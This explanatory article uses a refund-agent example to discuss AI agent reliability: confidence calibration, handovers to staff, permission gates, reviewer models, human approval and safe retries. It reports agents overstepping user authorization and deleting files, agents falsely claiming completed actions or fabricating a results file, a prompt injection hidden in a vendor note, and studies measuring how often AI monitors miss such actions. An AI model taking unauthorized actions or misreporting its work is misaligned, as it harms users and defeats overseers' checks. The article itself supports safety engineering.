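This measure is called AUROC. If ties count as half, a score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

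Suppose two agents each get 95% of refunds right:

| Agent | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its score to decide which refunds to check. The timid agent's scores are far too low, yet the shop could catch every mistake by handing over all the refunds scored below 50%.

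Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If the shop has enough graded runs, it can check how often the agent was right when it reported 60% confidence and use that figure instead. Lin and colleagues did something similar with an agent that answered 300 research questions and estimated its chance of success at each step. The correction cut the average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but discrimination stayed at 0.59.

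A combined measure can hide the difference. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result, as their overall predictability score. The constant agent gets 0.95 and the timid one 0.84, although only the timid one is useful for deciding when to hand over.

### What the Princeton study found

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on tau-bench's customer service tasks but not noticeably on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a calibrated model that can't flag its own likely failures gives "a false sense of reliability".

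Princeton's leaderboard averages the two benchmarks. Across the 15 models, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, while discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate model ties for the lowest discrimination.

The improvement on customer service tasks also started from a low level. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose when they kept only the answers an agent was most confident about. For most models on tau-bench, this worked no better than keeping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited, and only modestly. These results are imprecise because an accurate model has few failures to rank among 26 tasks. Still, a company that uses an agent to handle refunds has little reason to trust the agent's own confidence without testing it.

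### When a refund is worth automating

Suppose a correct automatic decision saves the shop $5, the cost of ten minutes of staff time, and a wrong one costs $100 in repayments, complaints and lost customers. Handing the request to staff saves nothing and, for now, causes no mistakes. With a probability $p$ of being right, the agent should act only if

$$5p - 100(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{100}{105} \approx 95.2\%$$

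The refund agent is right 95% of the time, just below the threshold. Automating everything would lose a little money on each request:

$$0.95 \times \$5 - 0.05 \times \$100 = -\$0.25$$

Over 10,000 requests, that comes to $2,500 a week. Now suppose a confidence score can pick out 80% of requests on which the agent is 99% reliable. The shop automates those and gives the rest to staff:

$$0.80 \times (0.99 \times \$5 - 0.01 \times \$100) = \$3.16$$

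This gains $31,600 a week with the same agent. If the score were uninformative, the 80% would be a random selection with 95% accuracy, and the shop would lose 20 cents per request received.

A score that sorts requests this well has a discrimination of about 0.84. No model on Princeton's leaderboard averages that high, so the shop should test the score before relying on the $3.16. If it checks 62 random requests from the accepted group and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the group's accuracy is above the threshold.

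The threshold also depends on how well staff would handle the request. If staff get 2% of requests wrong, handing one over costs $2 on average, and the agent should act above 93.3%. If a wrong decision is easy to reverse and costs only $20, the threshold drops to 80%. At $1,000, it rises to 99.5%.

Lin and colleagues add that two runs with the same risk of failure may need different responses, because one may be easy to fix and the other impossible. Handing over is most useful before an irreversible step, so the shop should check confidence just before the payment.

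### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to gauge an agent's confidence is to ask the model. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task, which would be too late for refunds. They call this the only method available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces, but running an agent several times doesn't need special access either.

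An agent's stated confidence gets less reliable as a run goes on. Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro overestimated its chance of success by about 25 percentage points early in its runs and 61 points late in them, although the late figure rests on only 13 measurements. In household simulations of up to 50 steps, two smaller models ended up overconfident by 42 and 83 points. For one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, the step number alone predicted success better than the model's forecast, because failing runs tended to last longer. Any confidence score should therefore have to predict success better than the step count does. The shop already knows that its agent gets 97% of five-call refunds right and only 59% of forty-call ones.

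Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step and the whole run have a 50% chance of success, but multiplying gives 25%.

Another method is to run the agent several times on test copies of the shop's systems and act only if every run proposes the same refund. When the engineer replayed the kettle decision, the agent chose the wrong amount 30% of the time. If five runs are independent, they will all agree on the wrong amount only 0.2% of the time and on the right one 17% of the time, so most such requests will go to staff. At 3 cents a run, the four extra runs cost 12 cents. Long tasks cost more to repeat, and it can be hard to tell whether two different actions have the same effect. Agreement also doesn't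 help when the order record has the wrong price, because all five runs will read it.

A predictor trained on past runs can estimate which new runs are likely to fail. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that uses the whole trajectory, including the probabilities the model gave to its own words, instead of only the last action. Some providers don't release those probabilities, but the shop could train a simpler predictor on its graded runs, using features such as the number of linked orders and tool errors.

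Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to predict its own success. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in three simulated settings. Training improved how well its predictions separated successes from failures on recorded runs, raising discrimination scores from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The best result came from a simulated web shop. But in the other two settings, a predictor that saw only the step number and output length did better than the trained agent.

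In a live test, the trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. Recognizing likely failures by task would be enough for the steady agent that always fails on gift orders, but would help much less with an erratic agent that can fail on anything.

Conformal methods produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The shop would take several hundred past requests with known answers, have a model score the possible refunds for each, and find the cutoff score that the right refund reaches 95% of the time. For a new request, every amount that scores at or above the cutoff goes into the set. The agent pays $80 if that is the only amount in the set, and hands the request over if the set contains both $80 and $40.

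The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but it assumes that new and old requests could be shuffled together without making a difference. A new refund policy or a holiday rush could break that assumption. So can the steps of a single run, because each depends on the ones before. If the method allows a 1% risk at each of five steps, the risk for the whole run is, in general, only guaranteed to be at most 5%. The 95% also applies to all requests together, so accuracy could be lower among the requests the agent would pay, which are those with only one amount in the set.

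### Do agents ask when something is missing?

If a customer who ordered a kettle and a toaster writes that "one of the things" broke, the agent could guess which one. With even odds and the same costs as before, guessing loses $47.50 on average, so asking is well worth it. A question is useful only if some possible answer would change what the agent does, so the agent should ask which item broke rather than what color the box was.

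Agents don't distinguish well between missing facts that would change the best plan and those that wouldn't. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with facts missing or out of date. The models' initial plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. In conversation, the agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similarly worded facts that didn't.

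Models also differ greatly in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, giving them a tool to question the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An agent can sometimes succeed despite missing information, so the ideal rate may be below 100%. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the run, respectively. For a refund desk, the timing is more worrying than the rate, because the agent might already have paid by then.

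Telling a model to ask more may not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They treat knowing when to ask and knowing how to ask as separate skills and train both. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, reports that extra questions can waste users' effort and that the irrelevant answers they add to the prompt offset any benefit.

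The shop can test its own agent with a design like that of *AM-Bench* (2026), which has seven versions of each of its 48 tasks, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing. The shop would write three versions of each of 50 refund requests, one complete, one missing a fact the refund depends on, and one missing an irrelevant fact. A simulated customer answers any questions. The agent should ask only when the important fact is missing, and it should ask before paying. To see whether the questions are worth the customer's time, the shop can also divide the improvement in correct refunds by the number of questions, as *LHAW* (2026) does.

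### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data from Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it, using 500,000 cases of each. These were the most common reasons:

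| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To fill in missing background or correct Claude | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a request that was vague or left something out | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
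| To ask for a login or other access it lacked | 12% | To do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a quarter of the stops concerned access or approval, which the agent would have needed even with a better confidence score. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, which suggests that Claude Code sometimes continued when it should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data don't measure how often the agent was right to stop.

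Programmers also watch their agent as it works and can interrupt it. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Customers can't watch a refund agent this way, so it has to stop itself or the harness has to stop it.

### What to hand over

A member of staff who receives only "refund request, low confidence" has to start again from the beginning. A good handover explains what the agent has done, what is uncertain and what remains:

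| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund for a kettle that the customer says arrived cracked |
| Done | Read order 5512 and the refund policy. No refund issued. Told the customer she will hear by noon tomorrow |
| Uncertain | The line on the lid in her photograph could be a crack or a reflection |
| Remains | Decide whether the kettle is damaged. If so, refund $80 to her card. Email her either way |

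The harness should fill in the "done" row from its own log. Agents often claim to have completed actions they haven't, and a reviewer who believes the refund has gone out won't send it. The note should also link to the photograph and the order so the reviewer can judge the evidence and not just the agent's description of it.

After a handover, the agent shouldn't be able to continue with the refund by itself, because it and the reviewer might both pay. If nobody responds by the deadline, the harness should alert someone else and tell the customer about the delay, rather than treat the silence as approval.

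### When reviewers have too many cases

Handing over 20% of requests gives staff 2,000 cases a week. At ten minutes each, that's 333 hours, or more than eight full-time jobs. The agent would have got 420 of those cases wrong (21%), so reviewers would find its answer correct in nearly four out of five. A reviewer who sees one correct answer after another may start approving them without checking them.

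If that happened with all 2,000 cases, the 420 mistakes would go through even though the confidence score still worked, and the shop would again lose about $2,500 a week, plus whatever it paid the reviewers.

Anthropic's data suggest that people check less over time. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic doesn't regard this as neglect, because the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. It argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. But it didn't measure how many mistakes either group caught.

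Suppose the shop has only three reviewers, with 120 hours a week between them. They can handle 720 cases properly. Lowering the threshold to shorten the queue would be expensive, since automating one of these cases loses $17.05 on average:

$$0.79 \times \$5 - 0.21 \times \$100 = -\$17.05$$

It would be cheaper to hire more reviewers or make some customers wait. The shop can also shrink the queue by fixing the most common cause of handovers. If many handovers happen because customers don't say which item broke, a required field for the item on the refund form would prevent them.

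To find out how many cases reviewers can handle, the shop can add 20 cases with known mistakes to the queue each week, using test orders so that no money moves. If reviewers catch 18 of them in a quiet week and 11 in a busy one, the busy week's queue was probably too long.

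## Check actions and answers before they take effect

Handing a request to staff helps only when something signals a problem. Nothing did with the $40 kettle refund, so the shop also needs checks that run regardless of how confident the agent is.

### Seven checks on one refund

The shop should run the most certain checks first. Code gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing, so it can screen every call and leave less for slower, less predictable checks. Here is what each check could do for the kettle refund:

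| Check | On this refund | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the permission | The agent can issue refunds but can't edit prices or delete orders | Any call outside its job | A wrong refund |
| Validate the arguments | The item is on the order, and the amount is its price | The $40 refund | $80 for a kettle that isn't damaged |
| Enforce written rules | Refunds above $200 per order need approval | A large refund split in two | Rules that need judgment, such as what counts as damage |
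| Preview or stage the change | The refund stays pending for an hour | One card that receives ten refunds | Anything nobody looks for |
| Compare with the real state | The harness rereads the order and its past refunds just before paying | A second payment after a timeout | A wrong price in the database |
| Ask a reviewer model | It compares the customer's message with the proposed call | A refund for the toaster when she meant the kettle | Anything it misreads in the same way as the agent |
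| Ask a person | A member of staff looks at the photograph | A reflection that looks like a crack | Anything they approve without reading |

Withholding a permission, which security engineers call least privilege, is the most certain check because nobody has to judge each action. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, mostly when users had turned off automatic review and the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, which points to the user's own folder, as a temporary directory, and deleted the real folder by mistake. A sandbox that excluded the folder would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

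A narrower refund tool works the same way. If the tool takes an item instead of an amount and looks up the price itself, the agent can't request $40 for an $80 kettle. Partial refunds would then need a separate tool or a staff member.

A tool might not enforce its owner's rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy in tau2-bench contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the airline's cancellation rules. The paper addresses this with a gate that compares each change with the rules and the current database before executing it.

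Code can enforce only part of a written policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned the enforceable parts of tau2-bench's three policies into 45 rules covering 43 tools. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. An automatic classifier estimated that built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and human labels suggest the true share is lower. For example, a permission rule can't fully enforce "never commit secrets" because it can block a file path but can't inspect the file's contents.

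To test a gate, the shop should count violations with a separately written set of rules, as *NOMOS* (2026) does. Otherwise, any rule missing from the gate will be missing from the test too.

A refusal should include a reason so that the agent can correct its request. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), rules blocked at least one action in 105 of 492 task-model combinations. In those cases, agents followed the policy better and completed at least as many tasks.

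Checking calls one at a time can miss a violation that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. The researchers built a monitor that records which data each file came from. Using it to block actions cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

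### Sort actions by reversibility and cost

Running every check on every call would be slow. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Rules first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The shop could sort its agent's actions like this:

| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
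|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Add a note to an order: code checks | Suspend a customer's account: code checks and a reviewer model |
| Hard to undo | Email a customer: code checks and a reviewer model | Refund $320 to a card: code checks, a reviewer model and a person |

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a score. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down how to undo its effect and gives that entry a confidence weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Code then scores each proposed action by its type. With invented weights, the shop's actions might score as follows:

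| Type of action | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | $w$ | Adding store credit: 1.00 |
| Reversible while a condition holds | $w$ if it holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the address before a parcel ships: 0.99 |
| Another tool makes up for it at a loss | $w \times (1 - \text{loss})$ | Refunding a card the shop can charge again for a fee: 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86 |
| Uses something up permanently | 0 | Destroying returned goods |
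| Has an effect outside the system | 0 | Sending an email |

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. The kettle refund would pass with 0.86, but the email would score 0, so POLAR would block both if the agent proposed them together. The $40 refund would score the same as the correct $80 one, because the score measures only whether an action can be undone.

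Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on tau2-bench's three sets of tasks. Average scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task set. On airline tasks, four models gained 11 to 18 percentage points, while the two strongest lost 7 and 12. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower, with GPT-OSS-120B falling from 46% to 21%. POLAR blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times because the entries for the return tool listed an effect outside the system. Customers often have good reason to return items, so some of those blocks were probably mistakes.

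The airline gains may come simply from refusing more often. Removing the entries that let POLAR approve changes on airline tasks made it act almost like a blanket ban on changes, yet the gain was 8.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the full version. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse, so an agent that couldn't change anything might pass up to 48%. With POLAR, all six models scored between 39% and 54%, including those that had started at 28% and 66%.

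The shop could still use reversibility scores to decide which actions need more checks, instead of blocking every action with a low score. POLAR has an option to ask the user for consent, but Kang and colleagues couldn't verify its results.

### Check the answer against the tool results

A wrong answer often conflicts with information the agent already has, and code can find some of those conflicts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* built a Monitor for agents with faulty tools. Once an error has appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the run after every step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times. When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor checks it in stages:

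1. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch.
2. For other answers, code extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. A model reviews whatever remains, but only to judge whether the agent answered a different question from the one asked.

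The recalculation comes first because a correct total may not appear in any tool result. When the Monitor rejects an answer, it tells the agent what to fix, and the agent can resubmit once. These are the results over 2,100 runs with tool faults:

| | No Monitor | Without stage 4 | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Confident false answer | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
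| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The full Monitor produced about 225 more correct answers and 136 fewer false ones. The paper doesn't report how much of this came from the corrections during the run. The reviews behind those corrections took an average of 6.4 model calls per run, and the agent took an average of 11 steps.

An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was made up, though the model had no way to verify it. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

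The Monitor helped least when a tool returned partial data. False answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without stage 4 didn't reduce them. The Monitor didn't act in 224 of those 324 runs because no error had appeared. If the agent receives only half the rows, its total can be wrong and still match them. The code also sometimes recomputed the wrong quantity and rejected a correct answer.

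The Monitor's checks would also pass the $40 kettle refund, because $40 appears in the order record as the price of the toaster. The shop still has to compare the refund with the kettle's own price before paying it. The email should go out only after the harness has confirmed the payment.

### What reviewer models miss

Coding agents provide the best data on reviewer models. Claude Code's "auto mode" and Codex's "Auto-review" use a model to approve or block risky actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. These error rates come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026). An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized.

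| Reviewer | Tested on | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by employees | – | 0.4% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9% |

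The two companies used different tests, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. Claude Code's miss rate for overeager actions was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A quick first pass missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second pass reasons about the flagged actions and can release them, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's history.

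Sandboxing leaves fewer actions to review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. After being blocked, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

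An independent test found much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The tasks were deliberately vague about the permitted scope. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that they meant only their own.

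When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones. A stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with GPT-5.6 Luna and 82 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Stating the rules also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns. The shop could give its agent and its reviewer the same sentence: "Refund only items the customer names, at the price on their order, to the card they used."

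It's less clear how much else the reviewer should see. Anthropic hides tool results and the agent's own messages from its reviewer so that neither hidden instructions nor the agent's arguments can sway it. But a refund reviewer that couldn't see the order couldn't confirm that $40 was the toaster's price. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models as reviewers with the rules stated, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. The shop can get most of both benefits by having the harness itself fetch the order and give the reviewer only the item names, prices and past refunds.

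The final decision must stay within the agent's limits. When the rules were stated, Codex's reviewer gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them, usually because their effects looked small or reversible. The shop should enforce its $200 limit in code so a reviewer's low risk rating can't override it.

### How well people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which may be reasonable because most of the commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence that people approve prompts too readily comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic's research vendor replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it, compared with 89% for auto mode. Testers blocked about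 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to promote.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the file contains.

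Letting people set rules in advance may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a short, simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who reviewed each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven, while those who set rules in advance blocked about 40%. Most of the rules required the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, people approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

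People do better when the prompt shows what an action will do. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
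| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance.

Volunteers who saw the consequence stopped 76% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers stopped 14%. One likely reason is that half the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, and people probably look harder when problems are common. At the shop, 95% of refunds are right, so staff who had to approve all of them might perform more like the testers. Making 10,000 approvals a week would also take 92 hours, at 33 seconds each.

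Human approval is most useful for rare, expensive decisions. An employee can phone the customer or notice a problem that no rule covers. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they don't approve everything automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The shop should ask its staff before issuing refunds above $200 or taking a few other hard-to-reverse actions. Each prompt should show the action's effect, such as "This will pay $320 to the card ending 4417. The customer says the coffee machine leaks. A photograph is attached."

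### Adding up the layers

Suppose the shop's first check catches 80% of the 500 wrong refunds each week and leaves 100. A second check catches half of all mistakes when used alone. If its misses are independent of the first check's, it will catch half of the remaining 100:

$$500 \times (1 - 0.80) \times (1 - 0.50) = 50$$

The second check could stop anywhere from none to all of the 100 refunds that the first one missed, depending on how many of the same mistakes it also misses.

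If the second check flags 3% of the 9,500 correct refunds, it adds 285 false alarms. At $5 for each refund handed over unnecessarily, those alarms cost $1,425 a week. A wrong refund costs $100, so the second check has to catch at least 15 mistakes a week that the first one missed to save money. If it catches 50, the shop gains $3,575 a week.

To measure the overlap, the shop should run both checks on the same set of known mistakes and let each give a verdict even when the other has already blocked the refund. Anthropic's experiment provides a real example, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

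| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier approved it | 6 | 110 |

People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. Together, a person and the classifier would have blocked 89.6% of commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for a person alone.

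The most important measure of the second check is the share of the first check's misses that it catches, and measuring this takes many test cases. If the shop tests 200 mistakes and the first check misses 40, a 50% catch rate on those 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The shop can narrow that margin by adding mistakes that the first check missed and that were discovered through complaints.

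The two checks are less likely to miss the same mistakes if they use different information. A rule that reads the order database won't repeat the agent's misreading of the prompt, but it will miss a price that is wrong in the database. A photograph of the customer's receipt could reveal that error.

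## Retry, fall back or undo

A blocked refund or a broken tool leaves the customer's request unfinished, so the agent has to decide what to do next. The right choice depends on the error:

| Kind of error | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The order system is briefly overloaded | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The error message asks for the amount in cents | Correct the call and send it again |
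| Refusal | The refund needs approval from staff | Stop and hand over |
| Ambiguous | The refund tool times out | Find out whether the money moved |

### One error, several ways to deliver it

Models often choose the wrong response to an error even when the error message is clear, partly because of where the message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 models with downloadable weights and 3 to 70 billion parameters. When the error text was in the tool's result, where a harness normally puts it, five of six models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call from the prompt and described it in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always repeated or corrected the call as they should.

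Deleting the failed call, however, made Llama 3.3 70B much less likely to stop after an error that no retry could fix. It stopped in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% with the ordinary format. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Adding the note this way worked best on average, though not for every model. At 30 points in real coding sessions, it led two models to choose the right next step 56% and 58% of the time, compared with less than 25% with the ordinary format.

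Woo and colleagues built the format into a software layer that detects errors, guesses their type from the wording and adds a sentence of advice. On ToolMaze, the layer raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32–70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, the tasks from Kraishan's study. Those tasks are scored on the final state after many steps, so one better decision may not change the result.

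The wording of an error message is also a weak guide to the kind of error. The layer gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, and a harness that was given the exact kind of each fault did 17 to 19 points better. The shop's engineers know what their tools' errors mean, so they should state the kind of error in the message.

The layer also helped a coding agent report failures. With the layer, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs in which a data service denied access. Without it, the agent wrote a made-up results file in five of 12 runs.

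However, the layer's rules usually treat "timed out" as a temporary error and prompt the model to repeat the call. This is sensible for a lookup, but repeating a payment call could pay a customer twice. Woo and colleagues would limit retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

### A refund that times out

Suppose a customer returns the $40 toaster from a $120 order. The harness sends the refund request, gets no reply for 30 seconds and reports a timeout. The request may never have arrived, the payment system may have paid but failed to get its reply through, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, the customer may receive $80. The shop's cap on total refunds wouldn't prevent this, because $80 is less than the $120 she paid for the order.

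The agent should therefore read the payment record before it does anything else. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well this works with nine recent models in a simulated company, where agents charged cards, sent emails and opened tickets. These are the results for the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

| What really happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
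|---|---|---|
| The action worked but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action worked but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The action was still in progress and finished 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The strongest models handle a lost reply well because they check before they retry. The prompt also told them to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the nine models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could have resolved.

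An agent that checks for a payment and finds none can't tell whether the request was lost or is still in progress. Li proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, the original request was lost, so the agent has to try again to finish the task, and it does so within ten minutes. In the second, the original is running 11 minutes late. The agent sees the same things and tries again, so both payments go through.

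Waiting solves the problem only if the payment system guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's test with a fixed 90-second delay, a rule that waited two minutes before checking led to the right number of actions in 99% of runs. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84% of runs.

### Keys that make a retry safe

An idempotency key is a label that the harness or the agent attaches to a request. The payment system saves the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the system returns the saved result and doesn't pay again.

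When Li let every tool accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs with delayed requests, agents retried 432 times with the original key and caused no duplicates. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key. Two retries used a new key that the agent had made up, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced a duplicate.

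The harness should therefore create the key, and the choice of fields matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key from the agent, the type of action, the full contents of the request and a time window. If the refund agent changes its stated reason from "cracked" to "arrived broken" when it retries, the key changes and the customer gets a second payment. A retry in the next time window also changes the key and leads to a second payment.

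A key with too few fields can cause the opposite error, silently blocking a legitimate refund. If the key contains only the order number and the amount, and a customer returns two $40 toasters from one order, the payment system will treat the second refund as a repeat. The agent will see a success, but the customer will be $40 short. A key made from the case number and the individual item avoids both errors.

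Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that a key must outlast the longest possible delay between two attempts. The default lifetime in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) is 24 hours, so if a refund failed on Friday and staff retried it on Monday, the retry would count as a new refund.

An even simpler protection is a tool that marks an item as refunded, so a second call for the same item changes nothing. Otherwise, the shop can use this procedure:

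1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates the key and records the refund as started.
2. After a timeout, it reads the payment record. If the refund is there, the agent moves on to the email.
3. If it isn't there, the harness sends the same request with the same key, provided the key is still valid.
4. If the payment system doesn't accept keys or guarantee a maximum delay, the harness doesn't send the refund again. It records the outcome as unknown and passes the case to staff.

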